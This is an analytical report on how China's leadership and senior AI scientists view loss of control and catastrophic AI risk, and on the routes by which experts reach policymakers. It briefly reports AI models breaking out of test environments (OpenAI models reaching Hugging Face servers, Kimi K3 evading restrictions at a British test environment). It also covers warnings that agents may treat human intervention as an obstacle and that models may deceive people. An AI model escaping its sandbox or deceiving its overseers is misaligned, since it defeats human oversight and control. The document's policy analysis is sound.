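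The byline, romanized as Qing Yuan, gives no post or institution, so nothing ties the article to a particular leader or ministry. It may be a pen name, as *Qiushi* printed an essay on AI in July under the name Wen Ping, which the newsletter Sinocism identifies as a pen name for commentaries. The November article therefore has the journal's authority but no known authority beyond that. *Qiushi*'s editors would be unlikely to print a warning about human survival if they expected the leadership to object, which suggests that such language is now permitted, though not necessarily that the Politburo has adopted it.

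jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, considers it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The same post mentions a more cautious interpretation, that the journal was giving its own view and policy had not changed. Eleven days later the journal's website ran the passage again in 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shortened version of the article. The sentence on human survival was still there, so it was probably not a slip that someone higher up had wanted removed.

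The translation of 智能爆发 is also uncertain. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take it more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which could mean only that AI is advancing very quickly. The rest of the article makes the stronger meaning more likely. Qing Yuan describes AI as a technology that can improve itself and writes that advanced agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, already show signs of continuous self-evolution. Under either reading, the article describes AI that changes itself and acquires goals nobody intended.

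The warning takes up one sentence in a long article. It comes at the end of a paragraph about faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on city water and power networks, and autonomous weapons, though Qing Yuan introduces it as the more alarming danger. The proposals at the end of the article are much milder. Qing Yuan wants countries to build trust by starting with less sensitive work, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. The article does not call for slower development. It blames export controls and exclusive clubs, without naming the countries behind them, for a loss of trust that has held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment.

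Little of the article's language on survival was new in China. Reuters found that an expert commentary on the cyberspace regulator's website had already said a 2025 principle on "preventing loss of control" was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development. According to MIRI, the national standards committee TC260 wrote in September 2026 that AI was trending towards "recursive self-improvement". The November article was new in putting such a warning in the journal from which officials learn the Party line.

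### What kind of control?

The case that leaders now take misaligned AI seriously, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, starts with Xi's phrase "always under human control" in his July speech. "Controllable" AI could just mean a well-censored chatbot or a Chinese chip, but "always under human control" is harder to read that way, especially in a passage that treats abuse as a separate problem. Party media also connected the speech to a real incident. That month OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, during a test of hacking skills, had broken out of their isolated environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website by 钟言 (2026), compares the models to a student who climbs out of an examination hall to search the teacher's desk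 for the answers. It also explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that covers the Earth in paperclips because it has no other goal, and concludes that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk.

In Shanghai, Xi asked governments to pay close attention to "inherent and derivative risks" (内生和衍生风险), which may be another clue. Arcesati thinks "inherent" may refer to safety flaws in the design of models, but officials and experts don't use the two words consistently. The *Qiushi* website commentary applied "derivative" to risks that arise when people use agents. In November Fang Binxing, a computer scientist known abroad as the father of China's internet censorship system, gave the word almost the opposite emphasis. *如何给智能体划边界* (肖 2026), a report on a state-run news site, quotes him defining derivative risk as an agent doing things that people neither want nor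 authorised, even though the technology has no defect.

Fang's explanation is close to that of Western safety researchers. He said an agent doesn't need to be conscious to be dangerous, because it will treat human intervention as an obstacle if its goal counts for more than its constraints. He blamed this on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results. He would let AI plan, improve itself and use resources and tools, but not rewrite its final goals, approve its own upgrades, expand its resources without limit or widen its own permissions. So Xi's phrase can cover misaligned AI, but Fang was speaking four months after Xi, and his definition doesn't establish what Xi meant.

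More of China's AI regulation concerns political control than the risk of AI escaping human control. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, an essay in the French magazine *Le Grand Continent*, Puel (2026) argues that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. When Z.ai applied to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors that it had to comply with at least half a dozen sets of AI rules and stop the spread of information the government considers illegal. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the New York Times that California's AI law requires companies to plan for a system that escapes human control, whereas Chinese rules concentrate on information and data protection.

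Singer made that comparison early in 2026, and Chinese rules have since moved some way towards the other concern. In May the cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" among the security risks. Developers must be able to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. This requirement suggests that officials worry about more than what chatbots tell the public. But an agent that deletes a company's files would count as an operational loss of control, so the guidelines don't show that officials have considered risks to human survival.

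Many uses of "controllable" are about self-reliance, but that meaning fits Xi's July speech badly. The usual phrase is 自主可控, roughly "independent and controllable", and it refers to technology that foreigners can't cut off. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of articles in 红旗文稿 (*Red Flag Manuscripts*), another Party journal, opens with Yang Jianlei calling for this kind of development and complaining about China's dependence on foreign chips. Yang describes AI as a tool for statistical modelling, with no mind of its own, and warns that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic mistakes. The article appeared in June, five weeks before Xi spoke in Shanghai, so Party writers were evidently under no instruction at that point to treat runaway AI as a serious danger.

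Losing "human control" can also mean that people surrender their judgment to algorithms, not only that a machine resists being switched off. *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always be a tool of humans"; Wen Ping, 2026), the *Qiushi* essay published two days before the Shanghai speech, warns of this danger. It argues that people become "data nodes" if AI decides who gets information, resources and opportunities and the public can't question it. The essay draws on Marx, Confucius and a Taoist story about a skilful butcher to argue that people must remain the masters of their tools. Arcesati took a *Qiushi* essay from the same week as a sign that the Party might be widening its idea of human control to include human judgment and power, whereas Western debates concentrate on superintelligence. Under this definition, people could lose control even to an obedient and accurate system, because everyone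 follows its advice.

Lu offers an explanation based on China's international standing. While Chinese models lagged far behind, she writes, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that Chinese developers are approaching the frontier and want foreign customers, leaders have a reason to show that they share other countries' concerns. Xi's speech supports this explanation. He spoke to an international audience in the week that China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and he combined the safety passage with criticism of countries that stretch the idea of national security or put their own security above others'. The *Qiushi* website commentary is even more useful to Chinese diplomacy, since it blames the Hugging Face break-in on America's market-led approach. That argument looked weaker after a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around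 the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August, as Reuters reported.

A desire for international standing can't fully explain these warnings. Xi gave his January warning to senior officials and his 8 July warning to Chinese scientists, and *Qiushi* is written mainly for Party members. A leader who wanted only to impress foreigners would have little need to warn his own officials. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. A government can also believe in a danger and enjoy the credit for mentioning it.

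The leadership has probably added a meaning to "control" without giving up the old ones. Xi and the Party's main journal now accept that AI systems might act against human intentions, which no comparable text acknowledged in 2018. Nothing they have published ranks that danger above unrest, cyberattacks or dependence on foreign technology, and Chen's essay suggests that at least one powerful ministry ranks it lower. Arcesati, who noticed the change in Xi's wording, still doubts that the leaders share the international safety community's concern about alignment. Since she wrote, the *Qiushi* article has weakened the argument that Party texts never describe AI as having goals of its own, but it is a single article by an author nobody can identify.

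### Faster adoption and tighter control

The government pushed harder for the use of AI as the warnings grew stronger. In its annual work report for 2026, it went beyond the AI+ programme of August 2025 and called for faster adoption of agents and large-scale commercial use in key industries, according to an article on 环球网, the website of the state-run *Global Times*. The new five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, also includes instructions for officials to deepen AI+. Regulators published guidelines on how to stop agents in the same spring that ministries were promoting them.

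Chinese officials don't see this as a contradiction. Their standard phrase is "coordinate development and security" (统筹发展和安全), a pairing that Xi spent six years trying to establish as general Party doctrine and applied to AI in his 8 July speech. Chen Zhimin's *People's Daily* article on the Shanghai speech, *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径* (陈, 2026), moves directly from AI+, chips and data centres to Xi's demand for human control, as if they were all part of one programme.

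The leadership has political reasons for both halves of the pairing. Economic growth supports the Party's legitimacy, as Singer told the New York Times, so rules that scared off investors would be politically dangerous. Falling behind the United States would be too. But an accident or a wave of fraud could turn the public against AI and cause the disorder that leaders fear, so safety measures support adoption as well as protecting people. On this view, the proper response to a dangerous technology is to supervise it better while using it more. The commentary on the Hugging Face break-in explicitly rejects refusing to develop or use AI. Qing Yuan ends the November article by comparing AI to a fine horse that people must learn to ride. Zhang Jun had also compared AI to a horse in 2023, but he wanted a stop button as well.

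Some people in China would go further than supervision. At a government-organised forum in March 2026, Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, argued that AI must never acquire abilities beyond human control, according to 中国发展研究基金会's *人工智能治理* (2026), a record of the discussion. In January, 人民日报 (2026), the *People's Daily*, printed the scientist Zeng Yi's view that it would be better to slow down a little and get safety right. But Li has retired from the ministry and Zeng is an expert, so neither can commit the government. In the statements discussed here, Xi, Ding and Chen never ask Chinese developers to slow down.

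The pairing also doesn't specify how much growth officials should give up for a given amount of safety. Leaders can change the balance without changing the words, so outsiders have to infer it from decisions. For example, China had tested and deployed self-driving cars more aggressively than any other country, and carmakers expected approval for more advanced systems in 2025. In March of that year, three university students died in a Xiaomi car while its assisted-driving mode was in use, and regulators slowed the approvals. A visible accident with known victims was enough to put security ahead of development in this one industry.

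Open-weight models are harder to control because their developers can't recall them after release. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, noted that Xi reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI in the Shanghai speech despite the growing risk. She expected stricter testing before release, but also saw a rare opportunity for China to make other countries dependent on its technology.

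## What Chinese AI experts believe about catastrophic risk

Several of China's most senior AI scientists have warned that advanced AI could escape human control or cause human extinction, some of them years before the Party's leaders mentioned such a danger. Others of similar standing think the danger is remote, or want China to catch up with the United States before worrying about it. They disagree more about when anyone could build a superhuman machine than about whether it would be dangerous. Very few of them publicly ask Chinese developers to slow down.

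### The 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence

In 2021 seven Chinese researchers published *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, one of the first substantial discussions of AGI in China. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* names Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who now chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, as one of the seven. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, identifies Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo in 2018, as another.

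Gao, Huang and their colleagues argued that a self-improving AGI could set off an "intelligence explosion". They wrote that without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Their reasons were that models are opaque, algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and a machine might develop a "consciousness" nobody could control. They wanted researchers to learn how models work internally, develop ways to align and control them, and agree on standards for training and security.

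The paper explains the danger more clearly than it explains how to prevent it. In one passage "consciousness" is something to build into a machine so that it learns as efficiently as a person does, and in another it is what lets the machine evade control. Its seven authors first call evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give AI human values, but a paragraph later they say this would be extremely difficult and that only a full emulation of the human brain would work. The paper is good evidence that senior Chinese scientists had thought about an AI catastrophe before ChatGPT existed, but not that they had a plan to prevent one.

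### Huang Tiejun on pauses and shields

Huang had been writing about superhuman machines since 2015, when he argued that nothing fundamental prevented people from building a "superbrain". He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humanity and that people might merge into it, but added that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". In 2024 he still expected machines to match people at everything in about 20 years.

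In 2023 Huang signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. Two years later he told an interviewer that the letter was why GPT-5 had not yet come out. That is implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. When the interviewer asked whether capability and safety were contradictory aims, Huang played on the Chinese word for contradiction, which combines the characters for "spear" and "shield". He said people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp.

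Huang did not withdraw his support for the pause, and someone could consistently support both a pause and building defences, since the pause would give time to build them. But the two have very different implications for international restraint, because a pause works only if foreign rivals also stop, while China can build defences alone. He has also asked for as much investment in handling risks as in development, though he doubted it would happen. His academy has not produced much safety research.

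### Yao, Zeng and Xue on superhuman AI

Andrew Yao is perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China. He won the Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, during three decades at American universities. In 2004 he moved to Tsinghua, where he set up a class whose graduates have founded leading AI companies. According to Sheehan, Yao began raising safety in talks around 2020 and spoke about it more often and more urgently from 2023. His stated reason, in a June 2025 warning, is that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." MIRI quotes this remark alongside his call for attention to "existential risks".

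Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is the most outspoken of the group. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term, and that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". In 2024 he compared how a superintelligence would see people to how people see ants. On a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said there was no scientific evidence that anyone could keep a superintelligence safe enough.

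Zeng also co-led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a long report for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. In it, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh write that humanity has no rigorous scientific guarantee that superintelligence would remain controllable. They advise caution in research, development and use until developers have established that such systems are safe. But they rank crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing dangers today, and call the likelihood of a catastrophe uncertain. People from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax contributed or commented, but a disclaimer says the conclusions are not the position of any individual or institution, so they can't count as company policy.

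Xue Lan, the Tsinghua policy scholar who has lectured to the Politburo, worries more about institutions. On the panel with Sanders, he called the existing agreements on AI fragmented and less effective than they should be. At a Hong Kong forum in December 2026, he warned that leading developers might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it. If he is right, a company that promised to stop at a dangerous threshold could cross it before noticing.

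Yao and Xue wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with the Western scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in October 2023. They warned that unchecked AI could lead to "the marginalization or extinction of humanity" and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

### Zhou Bowen, Zhang Bo and Zhang Ya-Qin

Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. He previously spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States and ran AI at the online retailer JD.com. His best-known idea is the "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety and capability should advance at equal rates, following a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. The law is hard to apply because there is no common unit for comparing gains in safety with gains in capability. Taken literally, it would require a developer to hold back a model whose safety had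 fallen behind, but Zhou has used it mainly to ask for more safety research.

He and his colleagues sort the methods for getting there into three layers. The first makes a model roughly follow human wishes, for example by training it on good answers. The second lets people inspect and correct the model, and in the third the model reflects on its own actions and values. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds the sorting odd in places and notes that some of the techniques listed, such as reading a model's internal workings, are still research goals. Zhou has also called for a move from making AI safe to making safe AI, but his laboratory trained the model meant to demonstrate this in a fairly standard way. Unlike Huang, he runs an organisation that does a great deal of safety work, including much of the best Chinese testing for dangerous capabilities.

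Zhang Bo, who helped found Tsinghua's AI research group in 1978, thinks people have already lost control of AI. He told a conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that scientists had expected this only once robots came close to human intelligence, yet "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks behave unpredictably and that nobody can fully explain them, not that AI was resisting being switched off. Deepfake fraud worried him most at the time, and he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons.

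Zhang's view on superintelligence is closer to Zeng's. He has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops what he calls subjective consciousness, and says that people should restrict machines more intelligent than themselves. He also sees a conflict between obedience and intelligence that better engineering may not remove. In his view, a machine that obeys completely can't be very intelligent, because it needs some freedom and initiative to become more intelligent.

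Zhang Ya-Qin's views are harder to determine. A former president of Baidu and the founding dean of a Tsinghua institute for AI in industry, he is among the senior figures Sheehan lists as having spoken publicly about AI safety in 2023. He was also a senior adviser to the international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio led, though that role didn't commit him to its conclusions. Neither fact shows how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

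### What Chinese experts have signed

Signed statements are easier to compare than speeches because the signers commit to exact words. Several of the Chinese signatures below come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists.

| Statement | Date | Chinese signatories include | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter | March 2023 | Huang Tiejun, Zeng Yi | A six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 |
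| Center for AI Safety statement | May 2023 | Zeng Yi | Priority worldwide for reducing the risk of extinction |
| First IDAIS meeting | Late 2023 | Andrew Yao and three other computer scientists | Joint strategies against frontier risks |
| IDAIS meeting in Beijing | March 2024 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Peng of Zhipu | Red lines that developers should not cross |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Zhipu, as a company | Safeguards on large models |

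Only the first of these calls for anyone to stop. The Beijing red lines come closest to level 3, a ban on particular capabilities. Qiao and colleagues cite them alongside the later Global Call for AI Red Lines, and say such initiatives would constrain abilities including unauthorised self-replication, deception and help with making weapons. Another IDAIS statement, from London in April 2026, warned that AI was reducing the expertise a person needs to misuse biology.

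Zhang Peng's signature is unusual because he runs Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which builds frontier models. Zhipu was the first Chinese company to join the Seoul commitments. But Sheehan found in 2024 that Chinese companies published little safety research compared with universities and American companies.

### Experts who want China to keep going

Gao Wen, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, told the World AI Conference in July 2024 that AGI was a distant possibility. At the same event, Yao and Zhou called for an urgent shift of research towards safety. Gao took a firmer position at the Hong Kong forum in December 2026, two days after Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published essays about slowing down. He said that "development is paramount", according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by the *South China Morning Post*.

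As an exception, Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. He and Huang feared roughly this kind of machine in 2021, so he may still think such machines are dangerous but judge that today's models do not pose that danger. The exception could soon matter, because the panellists in Hong Kong agreed that the industry is already dealing with AI that helps to build its successors.

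Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, told the forum that evidence and the market should decide the speed of AI development, rather than a few company chiefs. He suggested regulating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements and room for new designs. That would be a demanding standard, because a new aircraft model can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified it. Xinhua's report on the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (Xie, 2026), quotes the hosts on cooperation and clear legal responsibilities but leaves out the argument over slowing down.

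Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, took a different view in September 2026. He said that American developers might perceive risks that Chinese ones could not, because the Americans had far more computing power. Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they "could also feel the risks", he said, though he also wanted to balance development with managing risk (Reuters, *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, 2026). Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab also told the *Wall Street Journal* that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things, because progress is faster in the United States (Stan, *'Speed up their pace'*, 2026).

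Xu's premise is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A developer that can't yet see a danger could ask to look at the evidence of those who can, so the premise supports shared testing (level 2) as much as it supports speed. Chinese models have also shown some of the behaviour that worries Americans. Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment the month before Xu spoke. Huawei also has an interest in the matter, because it is China's main supplier of AI computing equipment. Xu said on the same day that it couldn't make enough to meet demand.

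Other sceptics care more about who is proposing a slowdown than about the technology. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a *Global Times* article, quotes Chinese experts who argue that Americans on both sides of the debate want to contain China. The newspaper chose those experts, so the article is a better guide to the newspaper's line than to opinion among scientists. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan, 2026) covers a wider range of technology and business media. It reports that much of the Chinese technical and policy community was sceptical of Amodei's motives or doubted that a slowdown was feasible, but had not rejected the idea outright. In conversation, some influential policy experts expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in a slower pace.

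### Company leaders on AI that improves itself

Some Chinese AI developers now speak openly about building the kind of system that the 2021 paper warned of. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, regards self-improvement as critical to reaching AGI and also as a new risk for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*). According to jacquesthibs, Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". In September 2026, a group of 35 Chinese researchers set out five levels of self-improving AI (The Rundown AI, 2026, *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors*).

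Chinese developers may work on AI self-improvement without calling it that. In February 2026 MiniMax, which other Chinese developers regard as purely commercial, said that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. A few months earlier, a state-backed institute in Shanghai had reported that its system found over 100 new neural network designs in two days, and presented the work as a contribution to the AI+ programme. Qian gives both examples in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* and concludes that outsiders who search Chinese statements for American terms will miss some of this work.

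Her account also helps explain why the danger seems less urgent to many Chinese scientists. In the American version of self-improvement, software writes better software, so progress could become very fast. Many leading Chinese figures, including Yao, Zhou and Zhang Bo, think human-level intelligence will also need a body, or at least experience of the physical world. A robot has to act, observe the result and learn from it, which takes much longer than running code. As Qian points out, this theory suits a country with many factories and too few chips, so scientists may believe it partly because it is convenient. If it is wrong, they would have less time to prepare than they expect.

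Other business leaders aren't much interested in AGI. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says China uses AI to solve practical problems while Americans pursue philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence. Gong Ke has also put bringing AI to everyone ahead of the grand narrative of AGI. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly expect human-level AI but not superintelligence. If so, they disagree with Zeng, whose fear of extinction depends on machines far more intelligent than people.

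### How common these views are

The scientists who speak at conferences and sign letters are a small, senior group, so their opinions can't show what share of China's AI researchers fear a catastrophe. The evidence about everyone else mostly concerns general attitudes. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reports high levels of optimism about AI among Chinese policymakers and the public. This is little evidence of what they think about extinction, because a person can expect AI to improve their work and still think it might one day escape control. A survey about 失控 would also be inconclusive unless it defined the word, which has two meanings.

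### Why experts speak

A scientist's concern about catastrophic risk is most credible when the scientist spoke early and had little to gain. Huang was writing about superhuman machines in 2015, long before AI safety became fashionable. Yao had already won his field's highest prize when he began warning about AI, so he hardly needed the warnings to win respect abroad. Prestige is harder to rule out as a motive for Zhou, who took up safety late, at least in public, but he does commit his laboratory's resources to it.

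Several of them have a financial reason to emphasise danger. Zhang Bo is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, and Zhou and Zeng both run organisations that do safety research. The same scrutiny should apply to people who play down the danger, such as Xu, whose company sells the computing equipment that faster development requires. These interests don't show that anyone's views are insincere, and Zhang may well have joined a security company because of his work on making AI reliable.

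The evidence from before the autumn of 2026 suggests that officials were not telling the scientists what to say. If they had been, Gao would probably not have called AGI distant at the same conference where Yao and Zhou demanded urgent action. The remarks in Hong Kong are harder to judge because they came after the foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's essay as fearmongering, which gave state scientists a reason to avoid endorsing a slowdown. But Gao had doubted for at least two years that AGI was near, so he may not have been following orders.

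Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo were probably not trying to mislead foreigners, because they mostly spoke to audiences at home. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* adds that such a deception would mainly shape Chinese public opinion instead. This argument can't rule out domestic motives, such as a wish for funding or influence. It applies less well to Xue and Zeng, because many of their best-known remarks come from UN meetings, joint papers and panels with foreigners. But in January 2026 the *People's Daily* printed Zeng's preference for slowing down a little, for readers at home.

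## How experts reach the leadership

Chinese scientists who worry about catastrophic AI risk do not decide policy, but many of them can make their case to people who do. They lecture, sit on committees, write restricted reports and help to draft laws and standards, and a few know the relevant officials personally. Outsiders rarely see what the scientists say through these channels. They mostly see who had access and what the Party and the ministries published afterwards.

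### Lecturing the Politburo

A Politburo lecture gives an expert the highest-ranking audience in the country but little freedom in what to say, because Party staff vet the text. Only Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning have given one on AI. Xue Lan has lectured the Politburo three times, most recently in 2019 on emergency management, according to ChinaTalk.

In July 2025, three months after his Politburo lecture, Zheng told the World AI Conference that AI was starting to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue on the conference, points out that he had not previously spoken in public about the safety of frontier AI. He may have told the Politburo the same thing in April, or he may have taken up the subject afterwards, when people began to treat him as the man who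 had briefed Xi on AI.

### Advisory committees and the academies

Chinese ministries appoint committees of outside experts, who comment on plans and sometimes write documents that the ministries issue. Sheehan observes that academics fill most of the seats on China's advisory bodies, whereas technology executives often dominate American debates on AI policy. The most important committee for AI risk belongs to the Ministry of Science and Technology. Xue chairs it and Zeng Yi is a member. In September 2021 the committee issued ethical norms for AI, including one to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The norms were not binding, and the ministry was already losing its leading role on AI to the CAC.

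The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering elect the country's most distinguished scientists as members and advise the government. Andrew Yao is a member of the Academy of Sciences, Gao and Zheng are members of the Academy of Engineering, and Zhang Ya-Qin is a foreign member of the Academy of Engineering. Officials are more likely to listen to members, but membership depends on political standing as well as research. In March 2026, the Academy of Sciences dropped Liu Guozhi, a former head of the military's science and technology commission, from its member list during a purge of the armed forces, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

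Larger scientific bodies mostly produce public statements. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework*, reports that 16 scientific and technological associations issued a joint initiative in April 2026 calling for AI that serves the public good and for safeguards against risk. A statement with so many signatories is more useful for showing that a position is respectable than for giving leaders new information.

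### Internal reports from universities and think tanks

Universities and think tanks also send internal reports to the leadership, which can lead to official action if a leader comments on them. These reports are restricted, so the closest substitute is the same people's published work, though they may be blunter in private.

Some experts already warn bluntly about AI risk in published work. In February 2025 Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, argued in a journal managed by the *People's Daily* that China should treat existential risk from AI as a matter of national security. He also proposed an institution to coordinate government, industry and researchers on safety, and mentioned the American AI safety institute as a possible model. The following month, researchers at a think tank under the Ministry of Science and Technology warned that AI could help people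 to design toxins or make a pathogen spread more easily. AI Safety in China, which summarises both articles, notes that one of those researchers, Xu Ye, had helped to draft several five-year plans and the 2017 national AI plan. Such drafting work gives Xu a second way to get ideas into policy, even if no leader reads the article.

Other advisers tell officials to worry less. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that artificial general intelligence could escape control, but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The think tank was probably the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which published a safety report in November 2025 and is a founding member of CnAISDA. So even the institutions closest to the worried scientists give leaders differing advice.

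### Draft laws and technical standards

Legal scholars can show officials what a rule would look like by drafting it themselves. The model AI law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences is the best known of several such drafts. Zhang Linghan, the lead author of a rival draft, argued in the *People's Daily* and *Legal Daily* that the government had not abandoned AI legislation when it changed its plans. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that she expected it to add AI provisions to existing laws instead, such as the road traffic law. Zhang has an interest in believing that the work on the drafts was not wasted, but the revised Cybersecurity Law did gain a clause on AI in 2025. If she is right, a provision from an expert draft could become binding without the draft passing, though outsiders would struggle to prove where it came from.

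Experts have more direct control over technical standards, because they write much of the text that testers and companies then use. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version introduced a system for grading risks. By late 2025 there was also a standard for AI emergencies, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes safety tests that CAICT runs and companies can register for. An expert who wants officials to recognise a new danger will probably find it easier to get it into a voluntary standard than into a speech by Xi, because the standard doesn't commit the leadership to anything.

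### Personal ties

In 2024 Xi sent Yao a public letter praising his scientific work. The letter is officially titled a reply, so Yao had evidently written first and his letter had reached Xi. The exchange shows that Yao had access to Xi, but not that he used it to discuss AI risk.

Fu Ying's connections are in the foreign ministry, where she was a vice-minister. She now leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. The centre has held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019, according to its report *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). It also brings together Chinese experts who might not otherwise meet. The military's National Defense University took part in a forum there in January 2026, according to CGAIG (2026), a research centre at Fudan University. Asia Society writes that the foreign ministry depends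 heavily on outsiders such as Xue and Fu because it cannot assess frontier models itself. This gives them influence over how China describes AI risk to foreigners. Their influence at home is harder to judge, because the ministry can't give orders to the security services or the economic planners.

Famous foreign scientists can also help experts reach leaders. In July 2025 Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI scientist, met Chen Jining, who is the Party secretary of Shanghai, a Politburo member and a former president of Tsinghua. Chen spoke of "coordinating development with safety". The official account does not specify which dangers they discussed, although Hinton talked about loss of control in his public speeches that week.

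### Sheehan's account of how ideas become rules

These channels supply what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas" in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). He describes policy as passing through a funnel with four layers. The first is a real-world problem. Party ideology, above all Xi's views, then determines whether the problem matters and what kinds of answer are acceptable. Academics, think tanks, journalists and companies debate the answers, and the Party and state bureaucracies choose among them and write the rules. The order is not strict, because a ministry can look for scholars who support what it already wants to do.

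The dates in Sheehan's 2024 article help trace one phrase on AI risk through much of this process. Gao, Huang Tiejun and their colleagues published their paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence in 2021. That September, Xue's committee called for AI to be "always under human control". In October 2023, Xi introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative that used almost the same words, and he repeated them in his Shanghai speech in July 2026.

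This is the best evidence that experts can supply the leadership with language on AI risk. The phrase is longer and more distinctive than "controllable", and a committee chaired by Xue published it two years before Xi used it. But the phrase also suited a Party that already wanted to control technology for other reasons, so Xi could have used it without sharing the experts' fears.

The phrase also took an unusual route, from a ministry's norms into diplomacy. The CAC's rules in those years dealt instead with recommendation feeds, deepfakes and chatbot content. They did require "safety/security evaluations", but mainly to catch politically sensitive or otherwise forbidden material. So the idea reached Xi well before it reached the regulators who could have imposed requirements on developers.

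### How CnAISDA came about

The China AI Safety and Development Association is the clearest case of Chinese experts getting an institution they wanted. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, traces it to a small group with good connections at home and abroad, including Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng. Several of the group already worked with Western scientists. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, for example, had started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell (Tsinghua AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026).

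A month later, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and invited China despite fierce objections. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology who had been an AI researcher, led the delegation. China signed a declaration warning that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the summit, which gave the Chinese experts something concrete to ask for.

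It also gave Beijing a diplomatic reason to agree. Other countries set up their own institutes, and in November 2024 these formed an international network of ten members in San Francisco. China had no official counterpart to send and was not a member, although some Chinese experts attended individual meetings. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) could not establish why China was outside the network. The organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have held off announcing an institute for fear that the network would turn them away.

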